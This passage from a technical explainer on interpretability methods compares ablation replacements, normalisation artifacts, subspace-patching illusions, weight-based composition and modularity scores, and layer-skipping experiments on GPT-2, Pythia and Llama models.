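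Optimal ablation also uses a constant, but the constant is trained to keep the loss as low as possible. The score measures how much worse the model does when the bridge carries no information about the particular text and misleads the model as little as possible.

### Missing information and false information

Li and Janson base their proposal on a distinction between two kinds of damage, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that later computation would have used. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the model treat one text as if it were another, or can contradict the remaining information and push later activations into states that never occurred in training.

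Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs that relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information is removed and the classifier responds sensibly, it gives each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of about 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong answer a probability of 100%, and the loss is infinite.

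They want a measure of importance to capture deletion alone. The optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

where *M*(*X*) is the full model's prediction and *M_A*(*X*, *a*) is its prediction with component *A* fixed at *a*. No replacement that is independent of the text can give a lower expected loss. The proof is short. A random replacement gives the average of the losses from many constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. Any extra loss from zeros, means or resampling must therefore be spoofing, because the optimal constant carries no more information about the text than they do.

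Li and Janson tested this on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. They found each constant by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean.

| Replacement | Importance under optimal ablation, as a share of importance under this replacement (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
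| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

A typical component looks about nine times as important under zero ablation as under optimal ablation. The components' ranking by importance also changes, so rescaling the zero-ablation scores would not correct them.

The optimal constant doesn't remove spoofing completely. If a component always conveys something definite, every constant may mislead to some extent. Li and Janson also acknowledge the opposite risk, that a well-chosen constant could activate mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste capacity, but the backup heads in the IOI circuit weaken this argument.

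*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. It counts a part of a network as unimportant on a given input only if the output stays the same no matter how much that part is ablated. By this standard, one harmless replacement would not show that *S* is independent of its external input.

### From importance to dependence

Li and Janson's inequality applies to bridges as well as components, because the proof requires only that the replacement be independent of the text. Replacing *S*'s external input with a fitted constant therefore gives the smallest possible rise in loss from withholding that input. In their circuit experiments, Li and Janson fitted constants for cut edges, one for each sender. A dependence score would need a constant for the external input to each member of *S*, and training would have to fit these constants together.

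But the loss score is a ratio, and its denominator also involves a replacement. In the verb example, suppose removing *S* leaves the model with equal probabilities for the two forms and a loss of 0.69. Cutting the external input with zeros then gives a loss score of 3.6, while the optimal constant gives 0.46. The lower score is also misleading. *S* gets all its information about the text from the bridge, but with an input of 4.56 it still shifts the model towards the more common singular. If the experimenter also replaces *S*'s output with its best constant in the denominator, removing *S* gives the same loss as cutting the input, 0.33, and the score is 1.

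For the output score, the best constant is the one that changes *S*'s output least, which may differ from the one that minimises the model's loss. If *S* is linear and the experimenter measures squared change, the mean is the best constant. Fitted constants are therefore most useful when *S* is strongly nonlinear or the score uses the loss.

### How far the choice moves real scores

In 2024, Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They then tried different methods on published circuits. The original figure of 87% for the IOI circuit came from replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with means, except at the token positions that the circuit specifies. When they instead cut every edge outside the circuit, still distinguishing between token positions, the median score was well over 100%. Resampling gave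 systematically lower scores than means, but the difference was statistically significant only for whole outputs, not edges. Ablating at every token position lowered the scores further.

The effect was larger in a circuit that the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model uses to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Replacing all the model's activations with means gave about 33% accuracy, the same as random guessing. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport gave 0%, because the replacement supplied a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% under that replacement.

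Later work has confirmed this sensitivity in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) identified circuits by giving every excluded edge its activation from a corrupted prompt. When mean activations replaced the corrupted ones, circuits for completing Python documentation in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The sensitivity seemed to grow with the number of edges ablated. This matters for measuring dependence because cutting all of a small sub-network's external input replaces almost everything it reads.

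The effect of choosing edges over whole outputs is less consistent. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied circuits for copying a token from earlier in a sequence in five Pythia models. They tested a core of edges that their search had selected under all conditions. Accuracy was 0.22 to 0.85 higher when they kept every outgoing edge of the components in that core than when they kept only the selected edges. For the IOI circuit, by contrast, Miller and colleagues had found that the edge-level test gave the higher score. The metrics may explain part of this difference, because a logit difference can exceed 100% when a cut removes influences that work against the right answer, while accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

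Makou and colleagues also show that the choice of replacement can create an apparent finding. They extracted circuits separately from texts with rare and common tokens. In the largest model, adding the edges found for only one frequency range to the core raised accuracy by 0.756 with activations from corrupted prompts, 0.141 with means and 0.004 with zeros. With corrupted activations, these edges helped slightly more on their own frequency range than on others, which looks like specialisation. This advantage was statistically significant in all five models with corrupted activations but in none with means, and it nearly vanished with zeros.

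Comparisons can be less sensitive to the choice of replacement than absolute scores. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used zero ablation on five models and found that removing the circuit for one task harmed another task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. Their conclusions held when they used means instead of zeros. Gong and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by how likely they were to be backups in the IOI circuit. Rankings based on ablating each head alone scored between 0.603 (zeros) and 0.753 (means), on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their conditional method, which targets backup behavior more directly by comparing a head's effect with and without the main heads, varied much less, scoring between 0.941 and 0.974 across four kinds of replacement.

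### Normalisation changes what was left alone

A replacement can also alter the part of the input that the experimenter meant to keep. Many models use RMS normalisation, which divides every entry of a vector by the vector's root mean square. Suppose *S* reads the vector (3, 4), where 3 is its own signal and 4 is external. The root mean square is

$$\sqrt{\frac{3^2 + 4^2}{2}} \approx 3.54$$

so *S* receives 3/3.54 = 0.85 as its own signal and 1.13 as the external one. Replacing the 4 with zero lowers the root mean square to 2.12, and the own signal becomes 3/2.12 = 1.41. It has grown by two thirds although nothing in it changed.

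If *S* copied the first entry and ignored the second, its output score would be 0.67 even though it used no information from the external signal. The distortion can be larger in an attention head. If the same thing happens to the inputs of both queries and keys, their product grows by a factor of 2.8, which concentrates the head's attention on fewer tokens.

The experimenter can instead freeze the divisor at 3.54. *S* then receives (0.85, 0), and the score reflects only the missing external signal. But *S* would never receive this vector in a normal run, because its root mean square is 0.6 and normalisation always produces vectors with a root mean square of 1. Replacing the 4 with −4 keeps the divisor the same without freezing it, but inserts a false signal. Resampled values often have about the right size, so they distort the scale less than zeros do. Means tend to be smaller than typical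 values, because variation in different directions cancels out.

Neither way of handling the divisor is wrong. Recomputing it shows what the model would do with the altered input, while freezing it isolates the information that the external signal carries. The gap between the two scores shows how much of the measured dependence comes from rescaling. (Gradient estimates have a separate problem at normalisation layers.)

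### Combinations that never occur

Realistic parts can combine into an unrealistic input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for swaps of single coordinates. For example, suppose *S*'s own signal and its external input always form a point within a circle of radius 5 centred on the origin. Both (5, 0) and (0, 5) can occur, but combining the own signal from the first with the external input from the second gives (5, 5), which lies outside the circle, about 7.1 from its centre.

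Such a point is harmless if later computation ignores the difference, but it can also produce the expected result for the wrong reason. In a toy network from Grant and colleagues, three hidden units feed a score, and a positive score means class A. Natural examples of class A activate only the first or second unit. Adding the average difference between the two classes to a class B example makes the score positive. In one of the two cases, however, this happens entirely through the third unit, which is inactive on every natural example. The experiment would then suggest that the network recognises class A through a mechanism it never uses on natural examples.

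Grant and colleagues regard any shift in activations that affects later layers as potentially harmful, and recommend reporting its size and testing the intervention in several contexts. Li and Janson are less concerned about unusual activations themselves, because the values in one layer nearly determine each other, so almost any internal intervention creates a combination that never occurs naturally. They are more concerned about false information, which an ordinary activation from the wrong text can also introduce. Both concerns apply to dependence scores, since *S* keeps its own signal from one text while its external input comes from elsewhere.

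### Patching a single direction

To test whether *S* uses one particular kind of information from outside, an experimenter can replace only one direction in the external input. Researchers often find such directions by training. Distributed alignment search, for instance, learns which directions to swap between two runs so that the model's answer changes as a hypothesis predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, warned that a direction found this way can control the output without being the one the model uses.

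Consider a layer with three values, (*a*, *b*, *c*), and an input *x*. The first value is always *x*, the second is always 0 and the third is always *x*. The output is 2*b* + *c*, so the network gets *x* through *c* alone and ignores *a*. Now patch from a run with *x* = 3 into a run with *x* = 1, along the direction that weights *a* and *b* equally:

1. The receiving run has the values (1, 0, 1) and the output 1. The donor run has (3, 0, 3) and the output 3.
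2. The average of *a* and *b* is 0.5 in the receiving run and 1.5 in the donor run.
3. Matching the donor along this direction adds 1 to both *a* and *b*, giving (2, 1, 1).
4. The output is now 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, exactly as in the donor run.

*a* varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while *b* affects the output but is normally inactive. The chosen direction combines the two, so when we patch along it, differences in *a* push *b* to a value it never otherwise takes. This makes the patch look like a complete success, although patching *a* or *b* separately would have no effect.

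Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the definition of an illusion, so the test for illusions can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also attributed the illusions reported in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

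The arithmetic of the toy case is correct either way, so the dispute is about how to recognise such cases in trained models and how common they are. Grant and colleagues point out that a dormant direction, by definition, doesn't vary across natural inputs, so any movement along it is a departure from normal activations. This suggests comparing activations before and after the patch. In the toy case, the comparison would show *b* moving from 0, its only natural value, to 1. Replacing the whole external input avoids having to choose a direction, but it can still create unnatural combinations with *S*'s own signal.

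### What to report with a score

A report of a dependence score should describe the replacement in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. For means and resampled values, the description should include which texts they came from, how many texts there were and whether the experimenter matched token positions. For a counterfactual, it should include what differs between the paired texts. For fitted constants, it should include the loss that training minimised, and the score should come from texts not used in the fitting.

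The experimenter should also report whether they replaced whole outputs or only the edges into *S*, at which positions, and whether normalisation could change as a result. For a loss score, they should report both the replacement used to remove *S* and the one used to cut its inputs. Since no single replacement suits every purpose, they should also include results from at least one alternative and some measure of how far the altered inputs are from natural ones.

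For example, "*S* has a dependence of 0.6" is too vague to interpret. A usable version would be "We replaced *S*'s external inputs (and, in the denominator, *S*'s own output) with their means at each position over 1,000 news articles, and recomputed normalisation. The loss score was 0.6. With values resampled from the same articles instead, it was 0.9."

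## Evidence from the weights alone

Unlike the scores described so far, measures based on the weights don't require running the model on text or choosing a replacement for the missing input. Training fixes which directions of the residual stream each component writes to and which ones later components read, so an experimenter can compare the two directly.

### Composition scores

Elhage and colleagues introduced the standard comparison for attention heads. Each head has an output matrix, *W_OV*, which turns what the head reads into what it writes, and an attention matrix, *W_QK*, which matches queries to keys. For an earlier head *w* and a later head *r*, the composition score for keys is

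$$C_K = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{r}\, W_{OV}^{w} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{r} \rVert_F \; \lVert W_{OV}^{w} \rVert_F}$$

The bars with an *F* stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score for queries uses the transpose of the later head's *W_QK*, and the score for values uses its *W_OV*. All three scores lie between 0 and 1.

Take a residual stream with only two dimensions. The writer *W* writes to the first dimension, and the reader *R* picks up the first with strength 3 and the second with strength 4:

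$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad RW = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The norms of *W*, *R* and *RW* are 1, 5 and 3, so the score is 3 / (5 × 1) = 0.6. If the writer wrote to the second dimension, the score would be 0.8. If the reader had zero weight on the writer's dimension, the score would be 0.

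These scores need a baseline because two unrelated heads will overlap somewhat by chance. In the example, the squared scores for the two possible writers are 0.36 and 0.64, which average 1/2. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) proves in general that if the writer's directions are rotated at random relative to the reader's, the squared score averages exactly 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions in the stream. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so the chance level for its scores is the square root of 1/768, or about 0.036. Even a score of 0.1 is nearly three times that level.

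A composition score doesn't measure dependence, even for a single edge. It is high when a writer and a reader concentrate on the same few directions. If *R* and *W* are both the 2×2 identity matrix, the reader receives everything the writer outputs, but the score is 0.71, the chance level for two dimensions, because the pair uses all directions equally. Multiplying the writer's weights by 100 would make its output dominate the reader's input, but it wouldn't change the score, because the top and bottom of the fraction would grow by the same factor.

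### A map of every connection

Wang extended the score from pairs of heads to every pair of components that could communicate directly. The components are attention heads, individual MLP neurons, the matrices that turn tokens and positions into vectors, and the matrix that turns the final vector into predictions. They form 18 kinds of connection. A neuron reads along one direction and writes along another, so the score between two neurons is the absolute value of the cosine between the first neuron's writing direction and the second neuron's reading direction.

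Wang mapped seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-2 small has 633 million candidate pairs, and scoring them all takes 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card. Normalisation is less of an obstacle here than in ablation experiments, because its fixed part can be folded into the reading matrices and the rest divides everything a component reads at one position by the same number. That division doesn't change the ranking of a component's senders, but it makes the absolute strength of each connection vary with the text.

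Training moves most head pairs' scores far from chance. In a randomly initialised GPT-2, about 2% of pairs score more than two standard deviations above chance and about 2% score that far below. In the trained GPT-2 small, 55% of pairs score that far above chance for keys and 34% score that far below. For values, 25% are above and 65% below, so most earlier heads write in directions that contribute little to later heads' values. In Pythia-160m, high scores for keys and queries appeared within the first 1,000 training steps, while low scores became common only later.

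A score far below chance makes a strong direct edge less likely. If the product *RW* were exactly zero, the writer could affect the reader directly only by changing the normalisation, whatever the text. The writer's information could still reach the reader through a component in between.

So many pairs score above chance that doing so does little to distinguish any particular pair. Wang therefore selected edges by comparing each pair's score with the typical score for the same kind of connection across the same number of layers. Among the heads of GPT-2 small, this left 1,051 of 28,512 candidate edges. He then split the graph into communities with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups with more internal connections than a random graph would have. The algorithm found five communities of 19 to 38 heads, each spanning at least eight of the model's twelve layers.

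One community of 30 heads contained all five heads that Wang had separately identified as induction heads by their behaviour, and two of the three main output heads of the IOI circuit. For each induction head, the highest-scoring sender to its keys was a previous-token head, consistent with the textbook account of induction.

### Testing the map by ablation

To test the community's causal role, Wang gave the models a sequence of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. A model can predict the second half only by copying from the first, so the fall in loss between the halves measures induction. He then replaced the outputs of chosen heads with their means. The table shows how much of this fall in loss each ablation removed.

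| Model | Heads in the community | Five induction heads only | Whole community | Random heads, matched by layer | Random heads from outside the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
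| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The result is clearest in GPT-2 small and medium, where random groups of the same size do little damage. GPT-Neo is so fragile that random groups do almost as much damage, and Wang treats this result as a caveat rather than evidence. The Pythia-2.8B community contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, so half of its layer-matched control group had to come from the community itself.

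This experiment measures the importance of a group of heads, so it doesn't test whether the selected edges carry information. It also doesn't show that the community can work without the rest of the model, since the heads outside it were still running normally. A head can also score high on weights but have little importance. In GPT-2 small, ablating the previous-token head that scored highest as a sender to the induction heads reduced induction by only 1.9%. The induction heads can apparently get the information they need from elsewhere when that head is missing.

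Wang's neuron experiment comes closer to testing the edges. He ranked the neurons of GPT-2 small by their combined scores as senders to the five induction heads. Ablating the top 100 reduced induction by less than 1%, but ablating the top 1,000 reduced it by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers. The ranking therefore helps identify which neurons matter for induction, although the ablated neurons could also have acted through other components.

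He also used the weights to choose two directions of the residual stream that many heads share and that carry mostly positional information. For the Pythia models, which have no matrix of position vectors, he also needed activations to find the positional directions. Deleting the two directions at every layer destroyed 82% to 96% of induction in six models. It also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7, compared with 0.51 from ablating the community in GPT-2 small. Because many edges use each direction, deleting it can't show which component depended on which.

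### Clustering a network and lesioning the clusters

Graph clustering also looks for groups in the weights, but it can start from the individual connections between neurons. In *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*, the researchers treated each neuron of a small image classifier as a node and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a connection. The classifiers were plain MLPs with four hidden layers and no residual stream, and the researchers had removed 90% of their weights by the end of training. The clustering algorithm looks for a division into *k* clusters with a low normalised cut:

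$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\text{weight between cluster } i \text{ and the rest}}{\text{total weight attached to the neurons of cluster } i}$$

Dividing this by *k* gives roughly the share of a cluster's attached weight that leads outside it. Networks trained with dropout on pictures of clothing had an average cut of 1.73 for four clusters, or about 43%. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer, the figure rose to about 50%. So the trained networks were more clustered than chance, but the researchers describe them as still "rather monolithic". Results also varied with the data. Without dropout, only one of ten networks trained on the photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset was more clustered than all of its shuffled versions. (The researchers later marked the paper as superseded by two others, so its numbers are most useful as an illustration of the method.)

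They then tested whether the clusters depend on each other, which required test images as well as weights. They divided one clothing network into ten clusters and lesioned the part of a cluster that lay in a single layer by setting all its incoming weights to zero. Such a piece counted as important if it met three conditions:

- Accuracy fell by more than one percentage point.
- The fall was larger than for any of 100 random sets of neurons of the same size in the same layer.
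- The piece made up at least 5% of its layer.

Nine pieces qualified. For each pair in different layers, the researchers removed one piece, *X*, and measured how much more accuracy the network lost when they removed the other, *Y*:

$$\delta(Y, X) = \ell(X \cup Y) - \ell(X)$$

Here *ℓ* is the loss of accuracy. *Y* counted as still important after *X* was removed if this extra loss exceeded one percentage point and the joint loss was larger than with any of 50 random sets in place of *Y*. In 17 of the 28 pairs, at least one piece stopped being important when the other was removed. The table gives four examples, in percentage points of accuracy. "Layer 1, cluster 3" means the part of cluster 3 in the first hidden layer.

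| Removed first (*X*) | Removed second (*Y*) | Cost of removing *Y* alone | Extra cost after removing *X* | *Y* still important? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, cluster 3 | Layer 4, cluster 9 | 1.4 | −0.3 | No |
| Layer 1, cluster 5 | Layer 4, cluster 9 | 1.4 | 0.2 | No |
| Layer 1, cluster 0 | Layer 2, cluster 2 | 3.5 | 14.6 | Yes |
| Layer 3, cluster 2 | Layer 4, cluster 2 | 2.8 | 19.9 | No |

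The researchers conjectured that if removing an earlier piece makes a later one unimportant, the later piece gets all its information from the earlier one. If removing the later piece makes the earlier one unimportant, they inferred that the earlier piece sends all its information to the later one. They used these rules to draw arrows between the pieces.

The first two rows show that the conjecture can't be literally true in every case. It implies that two pieces in the first layer are each the only source for the same piece in the fourth, although neither can send anything to the other. More likely, the later piece needs both.

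The direction of the arrows is also an assumption, based only on the order of the layers. The lesions can show that two pieces interact, but the interaction has the same value whichever piece comes first. Suppose a third group of neurons needs signals from both *X* and *Y* to recognise a shoe. Removing either would stop the group from working, so removing the other as well would do no further harm. The rule would draw an arrow from *X* to *Y* even if they exchanged no information.

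The significance test and the threshold can also mislead. In the last row of the table, removing the second piece did seven times as much damage after the first was gone, but removing random sets of neurons did similar damage. The piece therefore counted as unimportant, which is evidence of information flow under the researchers' rule. Such a large increase could also mean that the two pieces do overlapping work. Elsewhere, removing one piece did 1.05 points of damage by itself but 0.7 points after another lesion, a small change that took the damage below the one-point threshold.

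### The isolation ratio

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle use a simpler measure of separation. In Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, it serves to compare ways of dividing up small networks that they had trained to navigate grids and to form separate modules. The isolation of a module *C* is

$$I(C) = \frac{W_{\text{int}}}{W_{\text{int}} + W_{\text{ext}}}$$

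where *W*_int is the sum of the absolute weights inside the module and *W*_ext is the sum of those that connect it to the rest of the network. A module with internal weights of 6 and external weights of 4 has an isolation of 0.6.

The ratio counts outgoing connections as well as incoming ones. If all 4 units of external weight lead out of the module, it receives nothing from the other modules and its dependence on them is zero, but its isolation is still 0.6. The normalised cut has the same problem because it ignores the direction of connections. A version intended to measure dependence should count only incoming external weights.

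Even that version would treat a weight that is never used like one that is used all the time. A connection delivers its weight multiplied by the activity of the sending neuron. Suppose the module's 4 units of external weight are all incoming, and 3 of them come from a neuron whose activity is zero on every real input. The module never receives anything through those connections, but they count in full. Leaving them out would raise the isolation from 0.6 to 6/7, or 0.86. Conversely, a small weight from a very active neuron is undercounted. A weight of 0.1 with an activity of 50 delivers 5, while a weight of 2 with an activity of 1 delivers 2.

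In networks with ReLU neurons, the ratio can change even when the function doesn't. For example, if a neuron has an incoming weight of 1 from inside its module and an outgoing weight of 1 to another module, its isolation is 0.5, counting only these two weights. Multiplying the incoming weight and any bias by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 leaves the signal to the other module unchanged, but raises the isolation to 10/10.1, or about 0.99.

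Besides isolation, Soligo and colleagues measure how well the modules found in the weights match groups of neurons whose activations are strongly correlated. Their algorithm merges modules when this raises the sum of the two measures. The activations provide some information about which neurons work together, but two neurons can be correlated without sending each other anything, for instance because they respond to the same input.

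### Large weights that do not help

An unused weight could be a harmless leftover from training, but some large weights make predictions worse. One source of such weights is superposition, in which a model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions. In a plane, for example, three directions can be at most 120° apart, so a component that reads along one of them also picks up half the strength of each of the other two, with the sign reversed. A weight-based measure would count these overlaps as connections.

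Anthropic researchers identified specific cases in a trained transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026). The model had one layer, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream with only 256 dimensions. To make its MLP block easier to interpret, they approximated it with a transcoder, a substitute trained to produce the same outputs from more specialised units called features. They then multiplied out the matrices between tokens, positions, features and predictions to get the "virtual weight" of each direct connection. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

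In one example, the model has to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" after reading the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any next token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

The researchers measured the effect of each weight in two ways. Its helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove it, which is negative for a harmful weight. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the predicted probabilities, whether for better or worse:

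$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

Here *a* lists what the weight adds to the logit of each possible next token, and the variance counts each token in proportion to its predicted probability *p*. Suppose one weight adds 5 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.0001, and another adds 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.5. The first has an effectiveness of 0.00125. The second has an effectiveness of 0.125, which is a hundred times higher, even though it adds only a fifth as much to the logit. Roughly the same thing happens with "utions". Other parts of the model outweigh it, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN".

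Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and effectiveness was a far better guide than size to which weights could be removed. But size was sometimes informative, as with a feature that responds to Chinese text, whose largest weights were helpful and favoured the fragments the model uses to build Chinese characters.

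Another feature in the same model is strongly active only on newline tokens, but its largest positive incoming weights come from positions in the text, so reading the direct weights alone would overstate its dependence on position. Positional information also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel, leaving a roughly constant input. The feature relies on attention to detect that the surrounding text is code, while direct weights from the current token stop it from responding to other kinds of whitespace.

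This model is tiny and has no normalisation, so the share of harmful weights could differ in larger models. Unused connections also occur in larger models. Transformer Circuits Thread notes that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, many virtual weights connect features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

### What could be transmitted and what is

The basic limitation of weight-based measures follows from how a head sends information. On a given text, what reaches the later head is *RWu*, where *u* is the attention-weighted average of the vectors that the earlier head reads. The weights fix *R* and *W*, but *u* comes from the text and from everything the model has computed so far. Suppose

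$$RW = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The later head receives a signal of 50 if *u* is (5, 0), but only 0.5 if *u* is (0, 5). If real texts only produced the second kind of input, the strong connection would never carry anything, and no calculation on these two matrices could show this.

Wang therefore describes his map as a chart of "potential connectivity, not traffic". In GPT-2 small, he found 2,066 pairs of neurons with a score of at least 0.5, although chance would produce essentially none. On ordinary text, the activations of these pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This suggests that many of the connections are in use, but measuring the correlations required running the model, and they don't show that the receiving neuron needs the signal.

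Weight-based scores are therefore most useful for choosing which connections to test. Narrowing 28,512 possible edges between heads to 1,051 makes it much more practical to cut each one and measure what changes.

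## Cutting inputs inside trained language models

Cutting whole layers takes far fewer runs than cutting single edges. A model with 80 layers has 3,160 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, but skipping one layer shows its effect on every later layer, so about 80 runs per text cover all the pairs. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) did this with Meta's 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*

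They wanted to know whether later layers build on results that earlier layers have computed, or mostly work independently. Most of their experiments used ten random problems from GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems. Earlier studies had found that removing layers from a model does little harm on most tasks but more on maths, where the result of one step should feed into the next. Late layers should therefore be most likely to build on each other when the model is solving maths problems.

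### Skipping one layer

The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on a problem and record the residual stream *h_l* that enters each layer *l*.
2. Run the same problem again but skip one layer, *s*, so that the next layer reads the same stream that layer *s* would have read.
3. For every later layer, compare what it adds to the stream in the two runs.

A layer's contribution is the stream after it minus the stream before it. With a bar marking the run with the skipped layer, the relative change in the contribution of layer *l* is

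$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar{h}_{l+1} - \bar{h}_l) \rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert}$$

This is the output score defined earlier, with layer *l* as the sub-network and one sender's output replaced by zero. The cut also changes the outputs of the layers between *s* and *l*, so the score measures a total effect. Csordás and colleagues took the maximum over all positions and all ten problems, which gives one number for each pair of layers.

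They also measured how much each skip changed the model's predictions, using the length of the difference between the next-token probabilities with and without the skip. If a skip moves 0.3 of probability from one token to another, this length is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42. The length measures how important the skipped layer is to the predictions, while the relative change measures how much a later layer depends on it.

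### Three versions of the cut

| Version | What the experimenter removes | Where they look for a change |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | Layer *s*'s contribution at every position | Every position in all later layers |
| Future tokens | Layer *s*'s contribution up to a randomly chosen position | Only the positions after that one |
| Local | Layer *s*'s contribution to the input of one later layer | That later layer only |

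In the future-tokens version, the effect can travel only through attention, so this version tests whether the model reuses what a layer computed when it processes later tokens. A layer that only adjusts the next-token prediction would have no effect here, however much it changed that prediction.

The local version measures a direct effect, so the later layer changes only if it reads layer *s*'s output itself.

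The formula Csordás and colleagues print for the local version appears to contain a mistake. It sets the altered input to *h_l* − *h_s*, but *h_s* is the entire stream entering layer *s*, including the embedding and everything earlier layers added. Suppose *h_s* is 10, layer *s* adds 1 and the layers between *s* and *l* add 2, so the input to layer *l* is normally 13. The printed formula would change that input to 3, while removing only layer *s*'s contribution would change it to 12.

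The accompanying text describes removing the layer's contribution. So do Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, who reused the default settings of the original code and describe subtracting "the stored contribution" of layer *s* from the later layer's input. The intended formula is therefore almost certainly

$$\bar{h}_l = h_l - (h_{s+1} - h_s)$$

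### Late layers affect the prediction more than each other

In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half had large effects on later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed later layers much less but changed the model's predictions about as much. In the future-tokens version, layers in the second half had almost no effect on later positions, apart from a few at the very top. Second-half layers also had much less effect than early layers on the predictions at those positions.

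Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers do important work refining the prediction of the next token, mostly independently of each other. The late layers can still rely heavily on the first half of the model, since skipping a layer there does change what they write.

A different method, the logit lens, supports the idea of refinement. It applies the model's final prediction step to the stream after an intermediate layer, without running the remaining layers. From around the middle of the network, these early predictions quickly became more like the final one, and their five most likely tokens overlapped more with the final five. This change began at about the depth where skipping a layer stopped affecting future tokens.

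In the local version, a few scattered pairs of layers, often far apart, had strong direct effects on each other. When Csordás and colleagues looked only at future tokens, these pairs resembled the two-step mechanism of induction heads.

Part of the low dependence may reflect how small each late layer's contribution is relative to the stream it joins. Csordás and colleagues found that this ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the layers, fell sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. The stream grows as layers add to it, and normalisation then scales the whole stream down. Removing a contribution of length 10 therefore changes the next layer's input much less when the stream has length 200 than when it has length 20.

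A late layer can therefore depend little on any single neighbour but heavily on many of them together. If forty layers each add a vector of length 10, their sum has length about 63 when the vectors are at right angles and 400 when they all point the same way. In the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, contributions tended to point in the same direction as the existing stream, so this accumulation could matter. To measure it, an experimenter would need to remove everything a late layer receives from the other late layers at once, because skipping layers one at a time can't capture their combined effect.

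### How far the result extends

The results were similar for the 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and for a version of the 70-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. The effect was weaker but still present in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. The conference version of *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* adds a third model family, OLMo 2.

Qwen 3 32B was an exception. Its late layers also had little effect on future predictions, but its early layers hardly used each other's outputs from earlier positions. Information from earlier positions began to matter at around layer 40, and a single layer seemed to collect most of it. The location of low dependence and the boundary between the two halves can therefore differ between models.

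The measured importance of late layers also depends on the test. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that late layers look dispensable when the test only scores the likelihood of given answers, but indispensable when the model has to generate text. A model can still pass a likelihood test if the correct option remains more likely than the others, but an early error in generated text can affect everything after it.

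### What ten problems and a maximum can support

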